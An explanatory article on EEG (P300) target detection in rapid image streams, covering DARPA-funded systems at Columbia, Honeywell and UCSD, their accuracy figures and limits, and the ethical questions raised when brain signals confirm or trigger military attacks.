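# EEG target detection and human judgment in military targeting

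## How a brain signal can mark an image as a target

EEG target detection uses a person's brain activity to find targets in images. The person watches a series of images, often ten or so a second, looking for an object such as a ship or a missile launcher. Electrodes on the scalp pick up the brain's electrical activity, and a program searches the recording for the response that usually follows when the person sees that object. Images that produce the response are marked as likely targets. Since 2005 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the United States military, has paid for such systems to sort satellite images and to warn soldiers of threats. Lawyers and ethicists have since asked what would follow if the same signal released a weapon.

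The original motive for EEG target detection was a shortage of skilled analysts. In *Rapid image analysis using neural signals*, a project that DARPA funded at Honeywell Laboratories and Oregon Health & Science University, Mathan, Erdogmus and colleagues (2008) observed that analysts remained scarce while imagery had become cheap to collect and store, and that the computer vision of the time was less sensitive than human vision. The satellite images in their trial covered more than 200 square kilometres each on average. An image that size can be cut into over 2,200 square tiles, each 300 metres on a side. At ten tiles a second, a person could in principle see them all in under four minutes, not counting pauses.

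Mantellassi and Madziwa (2025) describe a newer and broader version of the motive in *Neurotechnology in the Military Domain*, a primer from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research. Sensors and uncrewed vehicles produce ever more data, there is less time to make decisions, and some writers now regard the human as the least efficient part of the system. The primer lists faster analysis of surveillance data among the possible uses of brain-computer interfaces, but places most military neurotechnology at an early research stage. Civilian laboratories are still studying rapid serial visual presentation. In *A Decade of Rapid Serial Visual Presentation Paradigm in Brain-Computer Interface*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found 86 papers on the technique from 2015 to 2024.

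### The wave that follows a rare target

Electroencephalography (EEG) records the small voltages that brain activity produces at the scalp. It needs no surgery and tracks changes from one millisecond to the next, but the signal is noisy. Mathan and colleagues put the background activity at 10 to 100 microvolts (millionths of a volt) and the response to a single event at roughly 1 to 10. A blink or a facial twitch can hide the response completely.

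That response, called an event-related potential, is the change in the EEG that follows a particular event, such as the appearance of a picture. Researchers traditionally isolate it by presenting the same kind of stimulus many times, aligning the recordings to the moment each stimulus appears, and averaging them. Averaging tends to cancel out activity unrelated to the event, leaving a waveform with several peaks and troughs. Researchers distinguish these components by their delay, size, location on the scalp, and whether they are positive or negative.

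Target detection relies mostly on the P300, a positive wave that starts roughly 300 milliseconds after the stimulus and is largest towards the back of the head. It is usually demonstrated with the oddball task. In the classic version, a participant sees a series of letters, 80% X and 20% O, and responds to them by pressing a button. Other versions use tones or ask the participant to count the rare items silently. The rare items produce a larger P300 than the common ones. Yang, Xiang and Huang (2026), in *Decoding P300 as a shared neural mechanism for oddball target detection*, recorded 26 people and measured an average of about 3.5 microvolts for rare items and 1.25 for common ones.

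*Updating P300* (Polich, 2007), an influential review, describes several things besides the picture itself that affect the size of this wave. The wave is larger when targets are rarer. It is smaller when a second task demands the person's attention or when one target closely follows another, and it is generally smaller in people who watch without a task. A soldier who is tired, talking on the radio or seeing the third vehicle in two seconds therefore gives a worse signal than a volunteer in a quiet room, even if both see the vehicles equally well.

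The P300 wave includes the P3a and the P3b. The P3a is earlier and more frontal, and a striking item can evoke it even if the viewer was not looking for that item. The P3b, which engineers usually mean by "P300", appears over the back of the head and is tied to the task. It depends on the viewer's instructions as much as on the image. If one person is counting trucks and another is counting boats, the same photograph of a truck should produce a marked P3b only in the person counting trucks.

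The meaning of the P300 is less clear than how to produce it. According to the leading theory, the wave accompanies an update of the brain's working picture of its surroundings. Polich favoured a version of this theory but conceded that how and why the brain produces the P300 "remains elusive". The psychologist Rolf Verleger objected that any adequate picture of an oddball task would already include both the rare and the common item, so seeing an O should require no more updating than seeing an X. In response, Yang and colleagues trained a program on recordings from the oddball task and found that it could also tell apart conditions in a working-memory task, especially in the time window of the P300. They called this tentative evidence for the updating theory. Their caution seems right, because two tasks can share a brain response that doesn't reflect updating in either. *An event-related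 potentials account of brain predictive coding* likewise reports that how and why the wave occurs is not clearly understood.

The wave is regular enough for a program that sorts pictures, even though no settled theory explains what it represents. That gap matters to anyone who wants to treat the wave as a person's decision, as does the dispute over whether it comes before, with or after awareness of the target.

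### Why a button cannot keep up

Rapid serial visual presentation (RSVP) means showing images one after another in the same place on a screen. *EEGNet* (2016), which introduced a widely used program for classifying EEG, uses the term for rates of two images a second or more. Its example showed natural scenes at two a second, and a fifth of them contained a vehicle or a person. Systems for sorting imagery usually show 5 to 12 images a second. The next image appears before the viewer has time to look around the current one, so a target far from the point of gaze is easier to miss.

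At these speeds, more images appear before a viewer can respond by hand. *Development of a Game with a Purpose for Acquisition of Brain-Computer Interface Data* (2019) describes a game that showed five items a second and asked players to squeeze a switch when they recognised a target. The squeeze came about 500 milliseconds after the target on average, by which time two more items had appeared. At ten images a second, the same delay would span five images.

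When images appear at ten a second, a button press can only narrow the target down to a stretch of images, because reaction times vary from one press to the next by more than the gap between images. If every press came exactly half a second late, a program could find the target by counting back five images. But suppose a viewer takes 400 milliseconds to respond to one target and 650 to the next (invented figures). The program should then count back four images in the first case and six or seven in the second, and it has no way to determine which count is right. Some experiments collect only one response for a whole burst of images. In HeadIT's *RSVP Study*, viewers saw 12 satellite clips a second and gave one yes-or-no answer at the end of each 4.1-second burst, so a single press covers about 49 clips.

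In the squeeze-switch game, the P300 peaked at around 400 milliseconds, only a tenth of a second before the hand responded, although Mathan and colleagues had seen differences between target and non-target images from about 150 milliseconds in an earlier study with pictures of boats. The main advantage of the brain response is that its timing varies less than the hand's, so it can be matched to a particular image. Mathan and colleagues combined the EEG with key presses and gave the EEG twice the weight, but noted that the presses are the better guide for some people.

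Speed creates a second difficulty, because the program must decide from one noisy response. Averaging over many showings of the same picture would lose the time that RSVP saves. A program that decides this way is called a single-trial classifier. In the Honeywell work, it was first trained while the viewer watched streams with targets in known positions. The program took the EEG from one second before to one second after the onset of each image and learned which patterns across 32 electrodes went with targets. At ten images a second, each two-second stretch contains the viewer's reactions to about twenty pictures, and only the timing relative to the onset links a reaction to a particular picture. After training, the program scored each new image by how closely the viewer's response resembled a response to a target.

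### Hits, false alarms and rare targets

The system flags an image as a target when the image's score is above a threshold that someone has set. A flagged target is a hit, an unflagged target is a miss, and a flagged non-target is a false alarm. The hit rate, h, is the share of targets that the system flags, and the false-alarm rate, f, is the share of non-targets that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates.

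Each threshold gives a different hit rate and false-alarm rate. The ROC curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate as the threshold moves, and researchers often summarize it by the area under the curve, or AUC. The AUC equals the chance that the classifier scores a randomly chosen target above a randomly chosen non-target, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In the boat study, a classifier trained on the first twenty minutes of an hour's viewing reached an AUC of 0.90 or more on the last twenty.

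It is tempting to read 0.90 as "right nine times out of ten". That is a mistake, and a large one when targets are rare, because the AUC takes no account of how often targets occur. What an analyst or a commander wants to know is a different quantity: of the images that the system flags, how many really show a target? Let p be the share of targets among all images. Out of every N images, pN are targets and the system flags hpN of them; the other (1−p)N are not, and it flags f(1−p)N of those. The share of flagged images that are real targets is therefore

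$$\frac{hp}{hp + f(1-p)}$$

In a hypothetical search of 10,000 tiles, ten contain a launcher, so p is 0.001. A system that detects 90 per cent of targets and raises a false alarm on 5 per cent of the other tiles would find nine launchers, miss one and flag about 500 empty tiles. About 1.8 per cent of the flagged tiles would contain a launcher. In an oddball experiment with 20 per cent targets, about 82 per cent of the same system's flags would be correct.

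Those invented rates are also generous. Textbooks usually assume that the scores of targets and non-targets follow two bell curves of equal width. Under that assumption, a classifier with an AUC of 0.90 that catches nine in ten targets will also flag about three in ten non-targets. The share of real targets among the flagged tiles then falls to 0.3 per cent. For half the flagged tiles to be real targets, the system could raise only nine false alarms among the 9,990 empty tiles.

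When targets are rare, the P300 is larger and easier to detect, but more of the flagged images are false alarms. This may be acceptable for a first sort. An analyst inspects 509 tiles instead of 10,000, but misses one launcher in a tile that nobody will look at again. How much harm the 500 false alarms do depends on what happens to the flagged images next.

### Nomination, confirmation and trigger

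The mildest use of the signal is to nominate an image for later review. Honeywell's system did this by turning the scores into a map of hotspots laid over the satellite picture. Analysts then zoomed in on the hotspots to check for missile sites. A false alarm takes up a few seconds of a reviewer's attention.

Confirmation relies more heavily on the signal. Something else, typically a computer-vision program, has already proposed a target, and the viewer's brain response counts as the human "yes". For example, a drone's software might outline a vehicle on a screen and treat the operator's P300 as agreement. The formula still applies, but p is now the share of real targets among the machine's proposals. If half of them are real, about 95 per cent of confirmations would be correct at the invented rates of 90 and 5 per cent. Much of the improvement comes from the machine's earlier selection,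 and about one confirmed object in nineteen would still not be a real target.

If the P300 shrinks as targets become common, a classifier tuned on rare targets may miss more of them when half the proposals are real. Polich reports that the effect of frequency disappears when targets come at least six to eight seconds apart, so a slower display might solve the problem. But six seconds is plenty of time to press a button, so it is no longer obvious why one would read the brain signal instead.

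When the signal is used as a trigger, it starts an attack without any further human act. A gun fires when the classifier's score for the object in the operator's view passes the threshold, so a false alarm means a shot at the wrong object. A nomination system and a trigger can use the same electrodes and classifier, so accuracy figures from one use are little help in judging whether another is acceptable.

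All of these would be reactive brain-computer interfaces, which act on the brain's response to a stimulus. An active interface acts on a deliberate mental command, such as imagining a hand movement. The operator of a reactive system chooses to put on the cap and look for a certain kind of object, but does not choose each of her brain's responses.

### Finding a thing and deciding to attack it

A P300 in a target-detection task is evidence that an image matches what the viewer is looking for. Whether anyone may attack the thing in the image depends on facts that the match does not establish, such as whether a launcher is in working order, a wreck or a decoy, or whether a man with a rifle has just surrendered. It also matters who lives next door, and whether waiting an hour or using a smaller weapon would spare them. The law of armed conflict has tests for such questions, including distinction,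 which separates fighters and military objects from civilians, and proportionality, which weighs expected civilian harm against military advantage. Mantellassi and Madziwa name both among the rules that military neurotechnology may strain.

A viewer could take in little of this from Honeywell's tiles. The analysts were looking for surface-to-air missile sites, which from above typically appear as a few launchers arranged radially and linked by paths. Each tile covered 300 metres by 300, so a village 400 metres from the launchers would have been in a different tile. Each tile stayed on the screen for a tenth of a second, which was evidently long enough for trained analysts to recognise the pattern.

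Defenders of neural confirmation reasonably reply that people can do the judging beforehand. A commander establishes that an area has no civilians and that any launcher in it is hostile, then asks the operator to find launchers. The operator's brain response carries out a decision that the commander has already made with care. This seems right when an object's category is enough to decide whether it is a target and the situation doesn't change, and people already use many weapons this way. It works less well the more the decision depends on what the operator sees in the moment. A truck driver, for example, can get out with his hands up after the briefing. An experienced operator might notice and hold back, but a classifier trained only to separate trucks from empty road has no category for her hesitation, and the sight of the truck may already have produced the brain response.

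Mantellassi and Madziwa warn that closer integration of humans and machines could obscure where machine input ends and human judgement begins. The problem is especially clear in EEG target detection, where the viewer's brain does the recognising but she may not have judged the image. The classifier could return the same score whether she weighed what she saw and accepted it as a target, or only matched it to a pattern quickly and accurately, as a good sensor would, and left the judging to someone else or to no one.

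## Cortically coupled computer vision: sorting images by brain response at Columbia University

At Columbia University, the bioengineer Paul Sajda and his colleagues built an early system for picking out images by EEG, with money from DARPA. They called the approach cortically coupled computer vision, after the cortex, the outer layer of the brain. The system takes a randomly ordered stack of images and moves the likely targets towards the top. *Cortically coupled computer vision for rapid image search* (Gerson, Parra and Sajda, 2006) reported that the system moved an average of 92 per cent of the targets into the first tenth of a sequence of 2,500 images, across five viewers.

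The method predated the 2006 system by a few years. Parra, Alvino and colleagues (2002), in *Linear Spatial Integration for Single-Trial Detection in Encephalography*, combined signals from many sensors into one weighted sum to detect single responses. Sajda, Gerson and Parra (2003), in *High-throughput image search via single-trial event detection*, then applied linear discrimination to fast picture streams. Their viewers wore 87 electrodes, saw each natural image for 50 to 200 milliseconds, and released a button when they recognised a target. The 2006 system used 59 electrodes and processed the EEG in real time.

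### From 59 voltages to one score

Healy and Smeaton's *Optimising the Number of Channels in EEG-Augmented Image Search* describes the 2006 task as spotting pictures of a person in a forest among pictures of the forest alone. The images appeared in blocks of 100, at ten per second.

The program takes the stretch of EEG that follows each image and divides it into short windows, 50 milliseconds long in the 2006 system. Within a window it combines the voltages from all the electrodes into a single number:

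$$y = \mathbf{w}^{\mathsf T}\mathbf{x} = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_{59}x_{59}$$

**x** is the list of 59 voltages, one per electrode, and **w** is a list of 59 weights. The superscript T is matrix notation for multiplying each voltage by its weight and adding up the products. A positive weight makes a high voltage at that electrode count towards "target", a negative weight makes it count against, and a weight near zero gives the electrode little effect on the sum. In an invented example with only three electrodes, voltages of 6, 4 and −2 microvolts and weights of 0.5, 1 and −1 would give the window a score of 3 + 4 + 2 = 9.

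During training, a procedure called a linear discriminant finds the weights that best separate target scores from non-target scores. Each window has its own weights because the pattern of voltages across the scalp changes as the brain's response unfolds. Sajda, Pohlmeyer and colleagues (2010), in *In a Blink of an Eye and a Switch of a Transistor*, show this for one viewer, using a version with 64 electrodes and roughly 100-millisecond windows. Activity at the back of the head between 500 and 700 milliseconds matched the P3b, but frontal activity as late as 800 to 900 milliseconds also helped to separate targets from non-targets, so the classifier used more than the P300.

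A second weighted sum turns the window scores into one score for the image:

$$Y = v_1y_1 + v_2y_2 + \dots + v_Ky_K$$

K is the number of windows, y₁ is the first window's score, and v₁ is its weight in the total. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method for yes-or-no outcomes, sets these weights once the viewer has seen the whole training set. The program then sorts the images by Y, highest first.

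The program works in two steps to reduce the number of weights it must estimate. One second of EEG from 64 electrodes, with about 100 readings from each, contains about 6,400 voltages. A program that gave every voltage its own weight would have to estimate about 6,400 weights from perhaps a few dozen known targets, and would mostly fit noise. The two-step method uses 650 weights, 64 for each of ten windows plus one for each window as a whole. It also treats each reading within a window as a separate training example, so 50 images with ten readings per window provide 500 examples for estimating 64 weights. Those examples are not independent, as Sajda and colleagues acknowledge, but they do help the program estimate the noise.

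### How far the 92 per cent carries

A random order would put 10 per cent of the targets in the first tenth of the stack, so the system concentrated them about ninefold. The number of targets in those 250 images depends on how common targets were. *The brain as target image detector*, by Brouwer, van Erp and colleagues, describes the Columbia sequences as 50 to 100 images with one or two targets, or 1 to 4 per cent. At 2 per cent, the 2,500 images would include 50 targets. The first 250 images would then hold 46 targets and 204 other pictures, and the remaining 2,250 would hold the other four targets.

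That is a very good result for single EEG responses. If the scores follow two bell curves of equal width, it corresponds to an AUC of about 0.98. Sajda and colleagues later tested the two-step method on 14 recordings from five people who had viewed various types of images, and its average AUC was 0.76. Under the same bell-curve assumption, a classifier with that AUC would have to flag about two-thirds of the non-targets to catch 92 per cent of the targets. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because memory limits restricted the later test to 250 images per recording, which left little to train on. Two more elaborate methods reached 0.83 and 0.91 on the same recordings but needed too much computation to run live. The 92 per cent was measured with particular pictures and viewers, and may not hold for a new kind of imagery.

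According to Brouwer and colleagues, viewers in the Columbia experiments pressed or released a button either right after detecting a target or at the end of the sequence. If a viewer responds at once, the EEG that follows a target also contains the brain activity behind the finger movement. A classifier can pick that up, and would then partly be detecting the button press it was meant to replace. The Columbia group's *Single-trial analysis of EEG during rapid visual discrimination* reports that sorting by EEG improves image search over a purely behavioural response, which suggests that the brain signal adds information beyond that response.

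### Computer vision before the viewer

By 2010 the group had combined the EEG classifier with image-analysis software in two ways. When analysts can describe what they are looking for, the software searches the image first. It represents an object as an arrangement of simpler shapes, such as straight runways and buildings for an airfield. It assigns a confidence score to points across a satellite image and cuts out a small picture, called a chip, around each likely one. The engineers tuned the software to miss few targets, which meant accepting many false alarms, and relied on the viewer's EEG to rank the false alarms lower. Centring each candidate in its chip also helps, because the EEG response weakens when a target appears away from the point of gaze.

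Sajda and colleagues tried this with five people looking for surface-to-air missile sites in a greyscale satellite image of 27,552 by 16,324 pixels. They kept the software's 40 best candidates, mixed them with 760 distractor chips to keep targets rare, and showed all 800 at five per second. Ranking the candidates by EEG roughly halved the false alarms an analyst would have to accept to reach every real site among the 40. In a timed search, participants using the ranked list found targets four times as fast as when they searched the image unaided, with no increase in false alarms.

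How much of that gain came from the brain signal is unclear, because the timed search did not include the most obvious comparison, an analyst reviewing the software's 40 candidates without EEG. Showing 800 chips at five a second takes 160 seconds, or four seconds per candidate. A trained analyst could probably look at the 40 chips directly in that time and press a key for each. EEG would save more time if the list of candidates were longer, or if the candidates were rare enough to need fewer filler chips.

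This order of work also means that the software determines what the person sees. If it misses a missile site, no chip of that site enters the stream, so the viewer cannot find it even with better eyesight.

### Computer vision after the viewer

Analysts cannot always describe a target in advance. Sajda told MIT Technology Review that he also wanted to find things that analysts would consider "unusual". In such searches, the viewer looks at images first, and her brain responses give the software examples to work from. Wang, Pohlmeyer and colleagues (2009), in *Brain state decoding for rapid image retrieval*, proposed showing the viewer an initial subset of a collection and feeding the EEG results into a graph, a network of linked images.

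A Columbia patent application, *Rapid image annotation via brain state decoding and visual pattern mining* (2014), explains how the graph works. Every image in the collection is a node. Software compares the images by features such as colour, texture and edges, and gives each link a weight for how alike the two images are. It can then drop the weakest links, or keep only a fixed number of nearest neighbours for each image. The EEG classifier labels the images that the viewer has seen, and the software spreads those labels along the links. In a common form of the method, it chooses the scores f that make this total as small as possible:

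$$\sum_{i,j} a_{ij}(f_i - f_j)^2 + \mu \sum_{i \in L}(f_i - \ell_i)^2$$

The weight a is the similarity of images i and j, so the first sum grows when two similar images receive different scores. L is the set of images with EEG labels, and the label ℓ is 1 for a target and 0 for a non-target. The second sum grows when a labelled image's score differs from its label, and μ sets how much the second sum counts relative to the first.

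For example, an image that the viewer has never seen might have a similarity of 0.8 to a picture that the classifier labelled a target and 0.2 to one that it labelled a non-target. If the software holds those two labels fixed, the unseen image gets a score of 0.8. Every other image that resembles the first picture also rises, so one brain response lasting less than a second can raise the ranking of many images that no one has looked at, even if the response was a false alarm.

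Sajda and colleagues expected such errors and added a step they call self-tuning, which reverses the labels that fit worst with the rest of the graph. In their example, a viewer searching for, say, soldiers also notices a man with a striking hairstyle. The software can discard his picture because it looks unlike the others. Self-tuning should correct isolated mistakes, but it would help less if the viewer kept responding to civilians in camouflage jackets, because those pictures resemble one another and also resemble pictures of soldiers. Self-tuning could also overturn a correct response to an unusual-looking target.

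In a test of finding helipads in a satellite image, 45 per cent of the 20 highest-ranked tiles were wrong when the software ranked them by EEG alone, and 15 per cent were wrong when it also used the graph and self-tuning. Without self-tuning, the graph improved only marginally on the EEG. The error rate also depended on how many EEG labels the software used, and the group had not yet found a way to set that number automatically.

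Further rounds of viewing can add evidence. Pohlmeyer, Wang and colleagues (2011), in *Closing the loop in cortically-coupled computer vision*, described a system that alternates between the viewer's EEG scores and the software's measures of similarity, re-ranking the collection as it goes. Ušćumlić, Chavarriaga and Millán (2013), in *An Iterative Framework for EEG-based Image Search*, tested this design on more varied photographs at the Swiss university EPFL. Fifteen people silently counted eagles, tigers or trains as images appeared at four a second. After each round, the software spread the labels from the EEG through a collection of 1,382 images and chose the 200 with the highest scores for the next round. After four rounds, it ranked the collection by each image's average score.

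Depending on the target, the final top 200 images contained 62 per cent of the eagles in the collection, 68 per cent of the tigers or 40 per cent of the trains. A random 200 would contain about 14 per cent. The labels therefore spread usefully, even though the EEG classifier had an AUC below 0.75. But most of the retrieved images were still wrong. The proportions that Ušćumlić and colleagues give imply that the 200 included roughly 56 eagles, 50 tigers or 80 trains.

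The viewers detected targets much more accurately than the classifier did from their EEG. When ten of them later watched the same kind of stream and pressed a key whenever they saw a target, they responded correctly to about 91 per cent of the targets. The classifier also did worse when one target directly followed another, which is a drawback because the loop is meant to fill each new stream with more targets.

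Trains were the hardest case because they vary a good deal and the distractors included cars and aircraft. This counts against a claim by Sajda and colleagues that the classifier responds to interest in general and can therefore maintain its performance across types of imagery. The Swiss classifier, trained on elephants, cars, lions and butterflies, did transfer to new objects, but its accuracy depended on how easily viewers could tell the new target from its surroundings. A military search for one kind of truck among many others would probably resemble the search for trains.

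### A ranking for an analyst to check

Sajda and colleagues define image triage as reordering a collection so that the images of interest to a particular person at a particular time come first, with the time and effort of reordering counted against the result. Since no threshold cleanly separates targets from other images, it makes sense to rank the images and let the analyst decide how far down the list to go. She might open 50 images if she has little time, or 500 if she has more.

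An image ranks high only relative to the other images in the stack. Sorting 2,500 images produces a first 250 even if none of them contains a target. The score also comes from a classifier fitted to one viewer's EEG, so the score of 9 in the example above has no meaning outside that classifier.

In the Columbia system for satellite imagery, the ranked list went into RemoteView, a program that intelligence analysts already used. A toolbar let the analyst jump from one high-scoring place to the next. She could pan, zoom, mark objects, or ignore the list and search the rest of the image. Sajda and colleagues call this stage "final confirmation by the user", so the analyst makes the deciding identification, looking at the place for as long as she needs.

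Sajda and colleagues also saw the brain signal as a way to stop analysts from thinking too long. A person who answers by hand may "over-analyze" an image and say yes less readily than a first sort requires. The researchers suggested that the program could show the next image once it detects the recognition response, in effect forcing the analyst to lower her decision threshold. This is sensible when someone will inspect the image again, but it would be a serious fault in a system for confirming attacks, because an operator who keeps looking after she has recognised a vehicle may then notice children next to it.

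In the book chapter *Cortically-Coupled Computer Vision*, Sajda, Pohlmeyer and colleagues (2010) call brain signals the medium for communicating "the user's intentions and cognitive state". The method cannot show intentions, because the classifier detects only whether a scene seems relevant or has grabbed the viewer's attention. The man with the striking hairstyle grabbed attention although no one intended to find him. The group did not claim, however, that the system detects targets the viewer has not noticed. In their 2010 article, Sajda and colleagues assumed that viewers consciously processed every detection and said that they had no evidence of subliminal processing.

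### Later systems on the same design

Yu, Shen and colleagues in Singapore built what they describe as essentially the same kind of system. In *Single-Trial Event-Related Potential Based Rapid Image Triage System*, they claimed it could speed up the search for points of interest about tenfold. *Exploring EEG for Object Detection and Retrieval* (2015) again spread noisy yes-or-no labels from EEG to images the viewer had not seen.

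The success of deep learning created another use for the method, because neural networks need many labelled images for training. In *An EEG-based Image Annotation System*, Parekh, Subramanian and colleagues (2017) labelled up to ten images a second using a consumer EEG headset. After a program removed outliers from the flagged images, the system reached an F1 score of 0.88. F1 combines the hit rate with the share of flagged images that are real targets, and a perfect score is 1. A network trained on images labelled with the help of a person's brain responses may later classify new ones without that person.

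Research on target detection with rapid image streams has continued into the 2020s. *Group-member selection for RSVP-based collaborative brain-computer interfaces*, for example, concerns pooling the EEG of several viewers. The Columbia laboratory, LIINC, moved on to what it calls "opportunistic" interfaces, which use the brain's natural responses to objects and events in real surroundings. Users of these interfaces may not be searching for anything, so their reactions are weaker evidence of what they want than responses in a counting task.

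*Adaptive Cortically Constrained EEG-Vision Alignment for Zero-Shot Brain-to-Image Retrieval* (2026) also uses EEG to rank images, but does so to identify the picture a person was viewing. Its program converts the EEG and a set of candidate pictures into lists of numbers that it can compare directly, then ranks the pictures by their similarity to the EEG. The Columbia classifier only separated scenes that interested the viewer from scenes that did not, so an analyst had to open the image to find out what was in it.

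## DARPA's trials with satellite image analysts

Columbia had one of several teams in Neurotechnology for Intelligence Analysts, a DARPA program that began in 2005 and lasted about six years. Its intended customer was the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which studies satellite imagery for the United States military and intelligence services. Amy Kruse, who managed the program in its early years, hypothesized that human vision was still the best target detector in use, and that brain measurements could let an analyst review several times as much imagery.

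According to *Mind Meld for Sat Sort* (2005), Kruse told a DARPA conference that year that the brain can signal a discovery three times faster than the analyst can respond, and before the analyst is aware of it. In *Operational Neuroscience*, Kruse (2008) put the EEG detection at 200 milliseconds and the button press at 550. Saving 350 milliseconds per target hardly matters in a search that takes two hours, so any large gain had to come from showing images much faster than analysts normally look at them.

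### Three analysts and 16,807 clips

*Phase I Analysis Report for UCSD/SoCal NIA Team* (Makeig, 2007) describes a trial by a team led from the University of California, San Diego (UCSD), in which three volunteer analysts from the NGA looked for helipads in part of a large satellite image. The team cut the area into 16,807 small, overlapping clips and showed them at 12 a second, in bursts of 49. Two dummy clips followed each burst, because the sudden change to a blank screen evokes a brain response much like the one to a target. The EEG cap had 256 electrodes, and the program used about half of them.

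Sweeping across the image in strips, which analysts call "mowing the lawn", caused motion sickness at this speed, so the team grouped the clips into hexagonal clusters of seven and showed seven neighbouring clusters in each burst, shuffling the order. The analyst also saw a blurred and compressed view of the wider area around each clip, because experts rely heavily on context. Makeig gives the example of a nuclear power plant, which may look like any other building from above until the analyst follows the power lines and looks for water nearby.

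After each burst, the program coloured a map of the area by the estimated chance of a target in each place, and the analyst could pan and zoom to inspect it. The results for the three analysts are below, with the last two columns calculated from Makeig's figures.

| Analyst | Clips shown | Targets found | Targets missed | False positives | Clips flagged | Clips flagged ÷ 49 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
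| 1 | 16,366 | 93 | 13 | 5,149 | 5,242 | 106.98 |
| 2 | 16,813 | 103 | 11 | 1,859 | 1,962 | 40.04 |
| 3 | 16,806 | 100 | 14 | 2,153 | 2,253 | 45.98 |

On average, the system found 99 targets, missed 13 and raised 3,054 false positives in 16,662 clips. It flagged about 3,150 clips, or 19 per cent of the total. About 3 per cent of the flagged clips contained targets, nearly five times the 0.7 per cent among all clips. The system is useful as a first sort because it kept most of the targets, but someone still has to look through the flagged clips to find them.

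Makeig does not report a time for that review. At one second per clip, it would take about 53 minutes, on top of the 41 minutes the average analyst spent on the bursts. Someone panning across the map could go faster because neighbouring clips overlap, but a helipad half hidden at the edge of a clip may take more than a second to check.

### What the button press added

After each burst, the analysts pressed a button to report no target, one target or more than one, and the program used the answer to adjust its EEG scores for the clips in that burst. It scaled the scores to add up to one if the analyst reported one target, and to four if she reported more than one. If she reported none, it set them all to zero.

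Makeig explains the zeros with results from pilot tests. The program could not reliably detect brain responses to targets the viewer had failed to report, and scoring those bursts anyway produced too many false positives. An analyst's deliberate "no" therefore overrode anything the classifier had found in the preceding four seconds.

This rule explains why the AUC was much higher across bursts than within them. Across all the bursts that the analysts answered correctly, the AUC was 0.97 for each of the three analysts. Within the correctly answered bursts that contained a target, it was 0.65, 0.66 and 0.71, or about 0.67 on average. The overall AUC compares targets with non-targets from every burst. When an analyst correctly reports that a burst is empty, its 49 non-targets all score zero, so practically any target in another burst scores higher, and the EEG contributes nothing to those comparisons.

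The size of the effect is easy to estimate. A full search had 343 bursts, of which 45 contained targets. Suppose an analyst answers every burst correctly. The 298 empty bursts hold 14,602 non-targets, all with a score of zero, and the other 45 hold about 2,094 non-targets, which the EEG has to separate from the targets. The overall AUC is then

$$\frac{14{,}602 \times 1 + 2{,}094 \times 0.67}{14{,}602 + 2{,}094} \approx 0.96$$

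which is close to the reported 0.97. If the EEG scores had been pure guesswork, with 0.5 in place of 0.67, the result would still have been 0.94. Nearly all of the impressive figure comes from the analysts' own answers.

The totals in the table suggest that the button presses may have had an even larger effect. Each analyst's number of flagged clips is within two of a multiple of 49, the number of clips in a burst. If the totals were unrelated to burst size, all three would be that close about once in a thousand times. The simplest explanation is that any score above zero counted as a flag, so the system flagged every clip in every burst where the analyst reported a target, and no others. The first analyst would then have reported targets in 107 bursts, the second in 40 and the third in 46. This fits the other evidence, since 45 bursts contained targets and Makeig notes that the first analyst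 reported far more false detections than the other two.

This is an inference, because Makeig does not say what score a clip needed to count as flagged. If it is right, the 99 hits and 3,054 false positives measure how well three people answered a question about four seconds of imagery, and the same answers given without an EEG cap would have produced the same totals.

The brain signal could still have helped to rank the 49 clips inside a burst, but an AUC of 0.67 is weak. If the scores for targets and non-targets followed bell curves of equal width, a classifier with that AUC would have to keep about three-quarters of the non-targets in a burst to catch 90 per cent of the targets.

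The classifier had done much better in training. The second and third analysts trained it by looking for aeroplanes that the team had pasted into the clips, at most one per burst. In correctly answered bursts with a target, the AUC was 0.97 for one analyst and 0.93 for the other. The team switched to helipads for the test to show that the classifier responds to the act of detection and not to a particular shape, and the figures fell to 0.66 and 0.71. The change of target may not be the main cause, since the AUC for the first analyst, who trained on helipads, also fell, from 0.80 to 0.65.

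Makeig attributed the decline to the use of real imagery. Some helipads were faint or cut off at the edge of a clip, which slows recognition and delays the brain response. At 12 images a second, a delay of 80 milliseconds is enough to match the response to the wrong clip. Helipads also came in groups, and 11 of the 45 bursts with targets had more than three helipads. People who have just noticed one target often miss another that follows within half a second, here the next six clips.

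Makeig nevertheless wrote that the experiments "demonstrate conclusively" that EEG allows accurate discrimination at such speeds. The results support this for the clear, isolated targets in the training sessions, but not for the searches for real helipads, which were much closer to an analyst's work.

### A poor test of ordinary searching

Before the EEG sessions, each analyst searched a similar area in the ordinary way. They reported 36, 37 and 11 helipads out of 113, an average of 28, or 25 per cent. Makeig's text gives the average as "28%", apparently mistaking the number of helipads for a percentage. Either figure is far below the 89 per cent that the EEG system flagged.

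The comparison is nearly worthless, as Makeig largely admits. The team learned that it needed an ordinary search only just before the analysts arrived. It asked them only to report how many helipads they saw, and they seem to have worked quickly and carelessly. The second analyst took 14 minutes to report 37 helipads, and the third took 51 minutes to report 11. With results that vary this much, three people are too few to establish what an ordinary search can do.

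The analysts did not mark where the helipads were, so nobody could count their false alarms, and some of the 28 may not have been helipads. The comparison also has a more basic mismatch, because the ordinary search produced a final answer while the EEG session produced a list for checking. An analyst using a mouse would miss far fewer helipads if allowed to flag a fifth of the image without penalty.

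The times don't suggest that EEG saved labour in this trial. The analysts spent an average of 34 minutes on the ordinary search and 41 minutes on the bursts, before any review. But the areas differed in size, so the times don't show that the EEG method was slower either.

### Honeywell's better comparison

Honeywell's team made a more serious attempt to measure the gain. In *Neurotechnology for Image Analysis* (2006), Mathan, Ververs and colleagues first compared two groups searching the same satellite picture for three golf courses, an oil depot and a tanker. Six graduate students viewed images shown in rapid succession while their EEG was recorded, and 17 Honeywell engineers and scientists used ordinary mapping software. The students reached 80 per cent of the targets in 1.33 minutes on average, more than five times as fast as the Honeywell staff, who took 7.20 minutes.

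The two times measure different things. The students' time covers one or two passes through the images, but not zooming in to check. A hotspot on the resulting map counted as a hit if it overlapped a target. The engineers had to find each target themselves, and all 17 found all five, while two of the six students never got past 80 per cent. But the engineers had the advantage of knowing how many targets there were, so they could stop at the last one, which an analyst on the job could not do.

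As in San Diego, the results depended on a button press as well as the EEG. The students pressed a key when they saw a target, and the map showed scores only for images close to a key press. It would not have shown a strong brain response with no key press near it.

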